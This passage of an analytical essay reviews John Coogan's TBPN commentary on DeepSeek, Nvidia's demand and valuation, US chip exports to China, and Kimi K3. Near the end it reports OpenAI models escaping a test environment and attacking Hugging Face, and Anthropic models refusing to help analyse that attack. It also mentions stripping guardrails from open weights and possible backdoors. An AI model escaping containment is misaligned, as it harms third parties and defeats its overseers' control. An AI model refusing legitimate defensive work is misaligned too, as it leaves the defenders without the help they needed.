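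On Friday he had told TBPN's audience that DeepSeek had made "some fundamental innovations technically on the algorithm side", and had warned against calling the whole thing a copycat. This conflicts less than it seems to with what he said on Monday, because he was talking about different models. On Friday he was reading about the design of V2, with its many small experts and compressed memory, while on Monday he was talking mostly about R1 and its reasoning. But he also wavered during Monday's programme, saying that DeepSeek had cut the cost of inference with innovations "which are real", and later that it had come up with its own new tricks and then stolen a lot of data.

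He also understated some of the engineering because he misread it. The summary described how DeepSeek trained V3 with 8-bit numbers by dividing them into small tiles and blocks. Coogan took this to mean that the model used several blocks in place of a single word. The division actually compensates for a weakness of 8-bit numbers, which can't represent very large and very small values precisely at the same time. DeepSeek gives each tile or block its own scale, so an extreme value reduces precision only within its own tile or block.

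He said the part that "really frustrates" him was the essay's claim that DeepSeek had cracked one of AI's holy grails with R1. The first of his two replies was that AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, had already learned by playing against itself. The comparison is loose, because the rules of Go determined whether AlphaGo had won, while R1-Zero needed thousands of problems with known answers and started from a base model trained on trillions of tokens of human writing.

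His other reply was that OpenAI had done it first. He read from an article that The Information published in November 2023, just after OpenAI's board had fired and then reinstated Sam Altman. It described a model called Q* (pronounced "Q star") that could solve mathematics problems it had not seen before, and traced the work to GPT-Zero, a project that OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever had started in 2021. Coogan said that Q* was later renamed Strawberry and then released as o1, so DeepSeek was a year and a half behind.

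He was right that OpenAI came first. It had a reasoning model on sale four months before R1, and the reporting on Q* dates its lead even earlier. But outsiders knew from o1 only that a model could learn to reason, not which of many possible methods worked. DeepSeek's paper described a surprisingly simple one. R1-Zero made its fivefold gain on AIME with no worked examples to imitate and no second model to judge its reasoning, only simple programs that checked its answers and their format. Emanuel's essay stressed these programs because a check against a known answer is harder to cheat than a grading model, which the model being trained can learn to fool.

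OpenAI may have found the same thing years earlier, but if so, it kept the finding to itself, and DeepSeek was the first to show it publicly. "One to many" is a fair description of R1 as a product, since o1 already existed and R1 was a far cheaper model of roughly the same kind. It doesn't fit R1-Zero, which was a research result. Coogan did say there might be a true breakthrough deep in the paper that he had missed.

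### Cheaper AI and the demand for chips

Coogan and Hays thought investors had drawn the wrong conclusion from cheap AI, as did many of the people whose posts they read out. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had posted a link to the Wikipedia article on the Jevons paradox late on Sunday night. Microsoft was spending tens of billions of dollars on data centres and needed the paradox to hold for AI, and Hays took the late hour of the post as a sign of alarm.

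Coogan's own reason was more concrete: he had long wanted a filter for X. He would describe what he likes to see, and a language model would read every post, reason carefully about each one and decide whether to show it to him. He wanted the same for his email and for every news article and link he opened. This had been far too expensive, but a filter that cost $300 a month at o1's price would cost about $11 at R1's, and someone might buy it. He expected cheaper models to create many uses like this, until people thought as little about the cost of running a model as about the computing needed to turn a phone's screen grey.

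That explains why people would use more AI. Whether they would use enough to keep the chips busy depends on how strongly demand responds to price, which economists call its elasticity. With an elasticity of *e*, and nothing else changing, a price that falls by a factor of *k* raises the quantity people buy by a factor of *k* to the power *e*. Total spending, which is price times quantity, changes by a factor of *k* to the power (*e* − 1). For the 27-fold difference between o1 and R1 the results are:

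| Elasticity of demand | Change in use | Change in total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 14 times as much | about half |
| 1.0 | 27 times as much | no change |
| 1.2 | 52 times as much | about 1.9 times as much |

So even a 14-fold increase in use would leave spending at about half its old level. Jevons's argument holds only if the elasticity of demand is above 1, and neither Coogan nor the people he quoted offered evidence of its value. Coogan's list of new uses makes a high elasticity plausible but doesn't establish it.

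The table also treats the whole price cut as a saving in computing power, as if an answer that costs 27 times less also needs 27 times less computing. But DeepSeek may have accepted a thinner profit margin than OpenAI. To the extent that a thinner margin explains the lower price, each answer needed as much computing as before, and any increase in use would mean more work for chips, whatever the elasticity.

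### Nvidia since then

Demand for chips grew after the crash rather than collapsing. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, more than three times its revenue in the last quarter it had reported before the crash. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of that, up 110 percent from a year earlier. The industry's total spending on data centres is higher, because it also includes buildings, electricity and other companies' chips.

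Nvidia's market value recovered too. The fall had left the company worth about $2.9 trillion, and by early October 2026 its shares were at a record high that put it close to $6 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia on Verge of Becoming First Company With $6 Trillion Market Value* (2026). Jensen Huang had stepped down as chief executive by the time Nvidia announced its results on 17 November, as Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) noted. The shares then fell about 13 percent, according to AiSeek's *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026), which also mentions an accounting investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator. When Huang got his job back, Nvidia gained more than $950 billion in a day, according to Sputnik's *Nvidia Market Cap Adds Almost $1Trln After Huang's Return* (2026). News about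 who ran the company thus moved its value far more than DeepSeek had, which makes the share price a poor measure of the demand for computing.

Emanuel's narrower case has held up a little better than his estimate of demand. He thought the shares too expensive at about 20 times the coming year's sales, and investors now pay less for each dollar of sales. Nvidia expects to sell about $130 billion in the next quarter, and at that rate its $6 trillion value is between 11 and 12 times a year's sales. But sales grew fast enough that the company's value still doubled. His worry about margins has barely begun to come true. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing, gives a gross margin of 74.8 percent, almost the same as when he wrote, and a forecast of 71 to 72 percent for the next quarter.

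The same filing shows that the biggest cloud companies, several of which design their own chips, bought $60.1 billion of data-centre equipment from Nvidia in three months, roughly 70 percent more than a year before. Nvidia's sales to its other data-centre customers almost tripled. The cloud companies' own chips may be taking some of Nvidia's growth at those companies, but they have not replaced Nvidia's chips.

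None of this proves that the Jevons paradox applies to AI. Under the paradox, spending rises *because* efficiency improves, and there were other reasons for it to rise. Models became much more capable, which increased demand at any given price. Reasoning models generate far more tokens per question. Labs kept building larger clusters in the hope of future revenue. If the price elasticity of demand were only 0.8, a 27-fold fall in price would have halved spending on its own. But if demand at any given price had meanwhile grown sixfold for other reasons, total spending would still have tripled. To separate the two effects, economists would need data on how use of models of the same quality changed when only the price changed, and Nvidia's accounts don't include that data.

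### The App Store and the borrowed methods

DeepSeek's free app had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads on Apple's App Store by the day of the crash. Hays was suspicious because the app had only 227 reviews and its developer's name was a long string of Chinese characters. He suggested, without evidence, that China might have paid for downloads to cause panic. Coogan mentioned a rumour about bots, but he thought the app had real momentum. He doubted the lead would last, because the App Store's rankings reward momentum. Most people already had ChatGPT installed, and OpenAI could match DeepSeek's main attraction by giving its free users a reasoning model.

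He was right on both counts. Four days later, OpenAI gave free users a reasoning model, o3-mini, and ChatGPT went back above DeepSeek in the rankings. The forecast was fairly safe, though, because it is hard for any sudden hit to stay on top of a chart that rewards momentum. The rankings also don't measure how many people kept using DeepSeek's models through other companies' products, which was the use Hays had worried about.

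Coogan also predicted that American labs would quickly absorb whatever was new in DeepSeek's work, since the paper was public and, he said, "there's only a few secrets". The clearest example is visible reasoning. R1 showed users its reasoning as it worked, while o1 gave them a progress bar and a summary. Coogan called this probably DeepSeek's biggest innovation and said American apps should copy it. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, also displayed its reasoning. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, the first Llama built as a mixture of experts.

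It is harder to say how much of this the labs owed to DeepSeek. Mixtures of experts existed before DeepSeek, and Coogan guessed that American labs were already working on most of these savings. OpenAI and Anthropic publish little about how they train their models, so outsiders can see that features spread after January 2025 but can't tell whether the cheaper training methods also spread.

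## Chip sales, Chinese open models and Kimi K3, 2025 to 2026

The Trump administration banned sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in April 2025, allowed them again in July, and approved sales of the much stronger H200 in December. By then Coogan had become more open to selling American chips to China. Chinese labs kept publishing their models throughout this period, and in July 2026 one of those models came close enough to the best American models to start an argument in Washington about banning it.

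### Selling chips to China

The April ban closed one of the gaps RAND had listed. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia expected a charge of $5.5 billion but announced one of $4.5 billion in May. On TBPN on 16 April, Coogan said turning off the supply sounds easy on a newspaper's front page but is "much more complicated", because companies like Nvidia also have research centres and staff in China.

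He put the ban in the context of China's effort to build a chip industry, which began in 1978. A state project of the 1990s took so long that its factory was obsolete when production started, and in 2004 China still made only about a tenth of the chips it used. But the government kept funding the industry, and in 2015 it set a target of making 70 percent of China's chips at home by 2025. This history shows how hard the technology is to copy. It also shows that China wanted to replace foreign chips long before the United States restricted them, so lifting the restrictions would be unlikely to change that goal.

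When the administration reversed the ban on 14 July, the show discussed the decision with a guest, Zak Kukoff. TBPN Digest's *Nvidia's H20 China sales resume after Jensen meets Trump* (2025) summarises Kukoff's views and attributes none to Coogan. Kukoff thought some H20s would almost certainly reach the Chinese military, and he worried most about cyberattacks on American water, power and financial systems. He thought China wanted the H20 only as a stopgap before moving to Huawei's Ascend chips.

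On 8 December, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25 percent surcharge (Albergotti, 2025, *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China*). The H200 is a generation behind Nvidia's best, but Nvidia had not weakened it for export. On TBPN, Hays said nobody could still argue that such sales would leave China addicted to American technology. Coogan disagreed, saying that if cheap Nvidia chips flooded the market, Beijing would have to spend more to support its own chipmakers, and many Chinese researchers would stay with Nvidia because its software was easier to use. He had become "more receptive" to selling the chips.

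Hays offered Tesla as a counterexample. He thought that by building cars in China, Tesla had paid to educate the local competitors that overtook it. Coogan replied that Tesla manufactured in China, whereas Nvidia only did research there. He preferred to compare Nvidia to Chinese solar manufacturers, whose panels are so cheap that no American investor will fund a competing factory, and he implied that Nvidia could likewise discourage investment in Chinese chipmakers.

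That argument depends on Chinese companies being free to buy what they like. Trivium China's *China thinks twice about allowing imports of advanced Nvidia chips* (2025) cited a Financial Times report that regulators in Beijing were already discussing how to limit access to the H200, and The Information's *China Tells Tech Companies to Halt Nvidia H200 Chip Orders* reported that China had told companies to stop ordering it. Beijing could protect Huawei by refusing permission, but this would leave its AI labs short of good chips. Coogan also said little about the drawback for America, which is that the chips that tie Chinese engineers to Nvidia can also train Chinese models.

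How much that matters depends on how powerful AI will become. Coogan joked that "AI is fake, so it doesn't matter", then added more seriously that the comparison with the Manhattan Project was getting harder to make. Tyler, the show's in-studio analyst, thought nearly all disagreements about AI policy came from different expectations of how powerful AI will be. Someone who expects AI to become as powerful as Amodei does should not sell China the chips, but there is little reason to refuse if you see AI as ordinary business software.

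### From Kimi K2 to GLM-5.2

Three former classmates from Tsinghua University founded Moonshot in 2023. The company released Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, in July 2025, and K2.5 followed in January 2026, according to MTS Live's *7/16*. DeepSeek had a preview version of V4 available by July 2026. When TBPN discussed Chinese labs in February 2026, the investor Bill Gurley, a guest, called their open models the biggest threat to American dominance of AI, according to the summary of TBPN's *Citrini Memo Reactions, Kim K Enters Energy Drinks, Jane Street Sued* (2026).

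Coogan's own reaction is clearer for GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu released on 13 June 2026. On TBPN's *Open-Source AI Battle, Google Throttles Meta, Micron Margins Moon* (2026), he said he had expected the argument about open models to be over by then, either because everyone could get the best AI cheaply or because open models had fallen far behind. A US government chart had pointed to the second outcome, but security researchers were now telling the Wall Street Journal that GLM-5.2 could match the latest American models at finding software bugs. Coogan concluded that the gap did not appear to be widening.

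Tyler agreed that nobody should dismiss GLM-5.2, but he doubted that it had a large market. Based on OpenRouter traffic, he thought customers wanted either the best model or a tiny, cheap one for repetitive work. GLM-5.2 was in between, and it used so many tokens that its answers were not always cheap, despite the low price per token.

Coogan saw two problems for the US. Labs would have less time to earn back the cost of a new model before a free one caught up. The government would find it harder to control who could use the best American models, because a company that waited three months for permission might find a Chinese model that was close enough in ability. The government had just tried such controls on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June, had to withdraw on 12 June and brought back on 1 July. In July, Coogan remarked on the contradiction that the government had banned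 an American model and was now considering whether to ban Chinese ones, but he did not say whether the June controls had been right.

### "The AI Cold War"

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights on 27 July. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as V3, and uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has built open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that the model had cut the Chinese lag to perhaps three to five months, from a previous estimate of six to nine that was debated. On one broad index of tests, only Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher.

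Coogan published *The AI Cold War* four days after the announcement, when OpenAI had owned TBPN for more than three months. He called K3 impressive but "not wildly surprising", and said it seemed to disprove the idea that open models would fall behind. He gave two accounts of K3, one innocent and one suspicious. In the innocent one, talented researchers found enough computing power to train a great model, and gave it away to attract attention, staff and paying customers for the hosted version. In the suspicious one, Moonshot used smuggled chips, extracted data from American models through intermediary companies, and perhaps had help from spies, all in an attempt to destroy American companies. Coogan thought the truth was "probably some mix of both".

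That is a safe guess, because the suspicious account combines several independent claims. Some have much stronger evidence than others.

The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 in violation of Anthropic's terms, according to MTS Live's *7/22*. On TBPN's *China's AI Push Sounds Alarms, Airplane Seat Debate, Chris Best Joins* (2026), Coogan and Tyler looked at a chart in which Kimi K3's wording resembled that of Fable and several older Anthropic models. Tyler warned that the chart was based on only a few prompts and that similar training methods could produce the same resemblance. Fable was publicly available for only about 18 days before K3 came out. That was long enough for a late round of training on Fable's answers, but Moonshot must have built most of K3 earlier. Lambert thought distillation had played a relatively small part at most.

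Coogan gave another reason for doubt on TBPN's *The AI Cold War, Odyssey Rips, Tyler Cowen Joins* (2026). The software company Vercel had found K3 very good at cybersecurity, but the American models that Moonshot could most easily have copied refuse much of that work. This argument is weaker than it sounds because, as Tyler pointed out a week later, a model can learn general skills from another model's answers and apply them to subjects those answers never covered.

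Kratsios also said Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips in breach of export controls. In the 20 July programme, Coogan pictured smugglers removing labels with a hair dryer and carrying chips off in a suitcase. Hays thought a Chinese lab could instead set up companies abroad and use rented chips over the internet. His version fits neither of the essay's two accounts, because a lab can use an overseas data centre without anyone smuggling chips into China.

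Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official who had joined OpenAI that month, suspected that Beijing allowed such releases mostly because it did not grasp how powerful AI could become. He thought Chinese labs released models openly because they lacked the chips to serve customers and knew that few people would pay for a second-best Chinese model. Lambert thought the labs had first opened their models to win users and feedback. Xi Jinping publicly backed open-source AI that week, but the Financial Times reported days later that China's commerce ministry was discussing limits on downloads of Chinese model weights. Those discussions make it unlikely that Beijing had a settled plan to ruin American labs by giving models away. Coogan offered no evidence that spies had helped Moonshot.

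### Cars, drones and solar panels

Coogan saw K3 as a small part of a larger competition. China had already done much the same with cars, drones and solar panels, he wrote, through a mixture of subsidies, alleged theft, lower costs and sometimes better companies. "No one wants to be GoPro," he wrote, referring to the American camera maker. In his view, consumers get cheap televisions, toys and AI in the short term, but over time a country can lose an industry and then depend on a rival that might spy on it or cut it off. Seven months earlier, he had hoped that American chips would have this effect on China.

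The comparison with solar panels is weakest on its most alarming point, that China could cut off supply. A country that stops making solar panels needs someone to keep selling them, but China cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded and could only withhold the next model. Free weights also make predatory pricing harder, because a company that sells below cost to ruin its competitors has to raise prices afterwards, and the old model would still be available for free.

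Agustin Lebron, a writer whose posts Coogan read out, also objected that if China drove OpenAI and Anthropic out of business and then raised its prices, new companies would enter the market. Coogan accepted some of this, but replied that an industry can lose its skills over a generation. He said America has few nuclear engineers because students came to see the field as a dead end, and that it could not quickly get AI researchers back either. This is his best argument for the comparison with manufacturing, but it depends on a long decline, and American labs were not short of money or recruits in July 2026.

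### A genius in the house

In the essay, Coogan is most enthusiastic about owning a model. Open models reminded him of Napster, the early file-sharing service, and he preferred "a single genius in my house" to a company's data centre full of them. His wish is realistic for smaller open models, but few households could run K3. Even at half a byte per parameter, its weights alone would fill 1.4 terabytes, the memory of 18 H100s. Those chips would cost about $430,000 at the price Coogan quoted in January 2025. K3's licence also contained a revenue-sharing clause, according to the summary of TBPN's *Open Source vs. Closed Source, NVIDIA Backs SSI* (2026), so the model was less free than the music on Napster.

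Coogan spoke only briefly about safety. He had not seen many reactions from people who worry about AI risk, but guessed they would be unhappy. He acknowledged that K3 gave attackers another tool, and took comfort in the "roughly 6 months" that defenders had already had with the best American models. By the dates he gave on air a week later, Anthropic had announced Mythos, its restricted model with strong hacking skills, on 7 April, less than four months before K3's weights were due. He also admitted then that small businesses and regional hospitals might never set up proper defences, however long they had.

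Coogan ended by saying the news did "not have me blackpilling in the slightest", using internet slang for giving in to despair. He expected people to find uses both for expensive frontier models and for slightly weaker ones that cost almost nothing. K3 was not yet that cheap. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, which Coogan put at 20 to 30 percent below the frontier models. Like GLM-5.2, K3 used a lot of tokens, which could cancel out the saving. Coogan expected other companies to bring the price down once they could run the weights themselves.

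Ben Thompson was calm for a different reason. According to the essay's summary, he thought the frontier labs' prices reflected a shortage of computing power, so K3 did not show that Chinese companies had a lasting cost advantage. Moonshot ran out of capacity and paused new subscriptions within days, which is some evidence of a shortage, but the American labs' prices would lose that protection once the shortage ended.

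### Whether to ban Chinese models

The essay includes a report that the administration was exploring a ban on Chinese models, but no opinion on whether the US should ban them. That month's argument was more about who would pay for American AI if a free model was nearly as good, and less about K3's quality.

Ball warned that if open models came to dominate, AI might become a public service provided by the state, which he called "full AI communism". He argued that labs pay for each new model with money they earn or raise on the strength of the last one, so free competitors slow the whole industry down. He later said he was predicting government pressure against Chinese models, not recommending it. Lambert accepted the economic argument but welcomed the result, because slower progress would leave more time to solve safety problems and power would be less concentrated in a few companies. Coogan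 thought "communism" applied only to the models, since the owners of data centres would still make a profit.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, read Ball's post as a confession that the big labs wanted regulation to hold back their competitors. Nearly 200 companies, including the startup investor Y Combinator, signed a letter asking the government not to block access. The founder Flo Crivello supported a ban even though his company had switched from Claude to DeepSeek. He said he could not "unilaterally disarm" by paying ten times as much while his competitors used the cheaper model. His position is consistent because a ban would also apply to his competitors.

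Coogan came closest to proposing a policy of his own on TBPN on 21 July. He doubted that a ban could work, citing music piracy, which he thought declined because Spotify and Apple offered something more convenient. He also asked how many steps removed from a Chinese model an American one had to be to no longer count as Chinese. Perplexity, for instance, had altered R1 and published its own version.

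Coogan agreed with the investor Nic Carter that the government does not owe OpenAI or Anthropic a business model. But he thought it did owe them help against spies and distillation, because American companies pay taxes and cannot easily sue a company in China. Gurley was not convinced that a court would consider it theft to use a product as designed. Coogan conceded that the labs would be unsympathetic victims because they had trained their models on other people's websites.

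His employer's interests don't explain all of this. He was more relaxed about K3 than the OpenAI and Anthropic executives whose warnings he read out, and he praised his employer's cheap competitors. But he clearly supported only one kind of government action, a crackdown on copying, and that would benefit OpenAI.

A hacking incident that month gave supporters of open models a practical argument. OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts open models. When Hugging Face staff asked Anthropic's models to help analyse the attack, the models refused on safety grounds, so the company used a Chinese open-weight model and expelled the intruders. A group led by Nvidia cited the case as proof that defenders need open models. On TBPN on 27 July, Coogan agreed that open models spread the ability to defend, and added that they potentially spread the ability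 to attack too. Anyone who has the weights can remove some of a model's guardrails or train it to be better at hacking.

Besides an outright ban, security officials in Washington had considered trade blacklists, warnings about Chinese AI companies and an executive order on open models, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Coogan read out on 21 July. The day before, on TBPN, he had read out an Axios report in which a source described something "slower and more durable" than a ban, with procurement rules, threats of blacklisting and public pressure on American companies. That is close to what Ball had predicted. Another source mentioned a push to publicise possible backdoors in Chinese models. Coogan thought finding any backdoors should be feasible, especially when a model runs in an American data centre.

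### The gap between Chinese and American models

In July 2026, Lambert ranked the labs by their best models and put Moonshot third, behind Anthropic and OpenAI but ahead of SpaceXAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. Tyler thought GLM-5.2 had been closer to a year behind the frontier, and that K3 was much nearer. On TBPN in June, though, he had mentioned a chart from the research group Epoch AI in which the gap between open and closed models had stayed fairly stable since 2023. One strong release is not enough to tell whether the gap is closing permanently or has only narrowed until the next American model comes out.

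In January 2025 Coogan had wondered whether R1 might be the last great model China could build before export controls held it back. R1 was not the last, but K3 does not show that Chinese labs can keep up without American chips. Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300s, if Kratsios was right, and Lambert had heard that Chinese labs were getting a meaningful amount of their training computing power by skirting the export controls.

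Efficiency explains part of the progress too. Moonshot said that changes to K3's design and training had made it about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning computing power into performance. Lambert added that catching up probably costs less than finding the next big advance, and that Chinese labs had fewer customers to serve, leaving more of their chips for training. K3's popularity weakened that last advantage, and Moonshot had to turn away new subscribers, much as Heim and Huang had expected in early 2025. Lambert expected American companies to make the best models, because they can raise more money, but he thought K3 should raise most people's estimate of the chance that China will take the lead outright.
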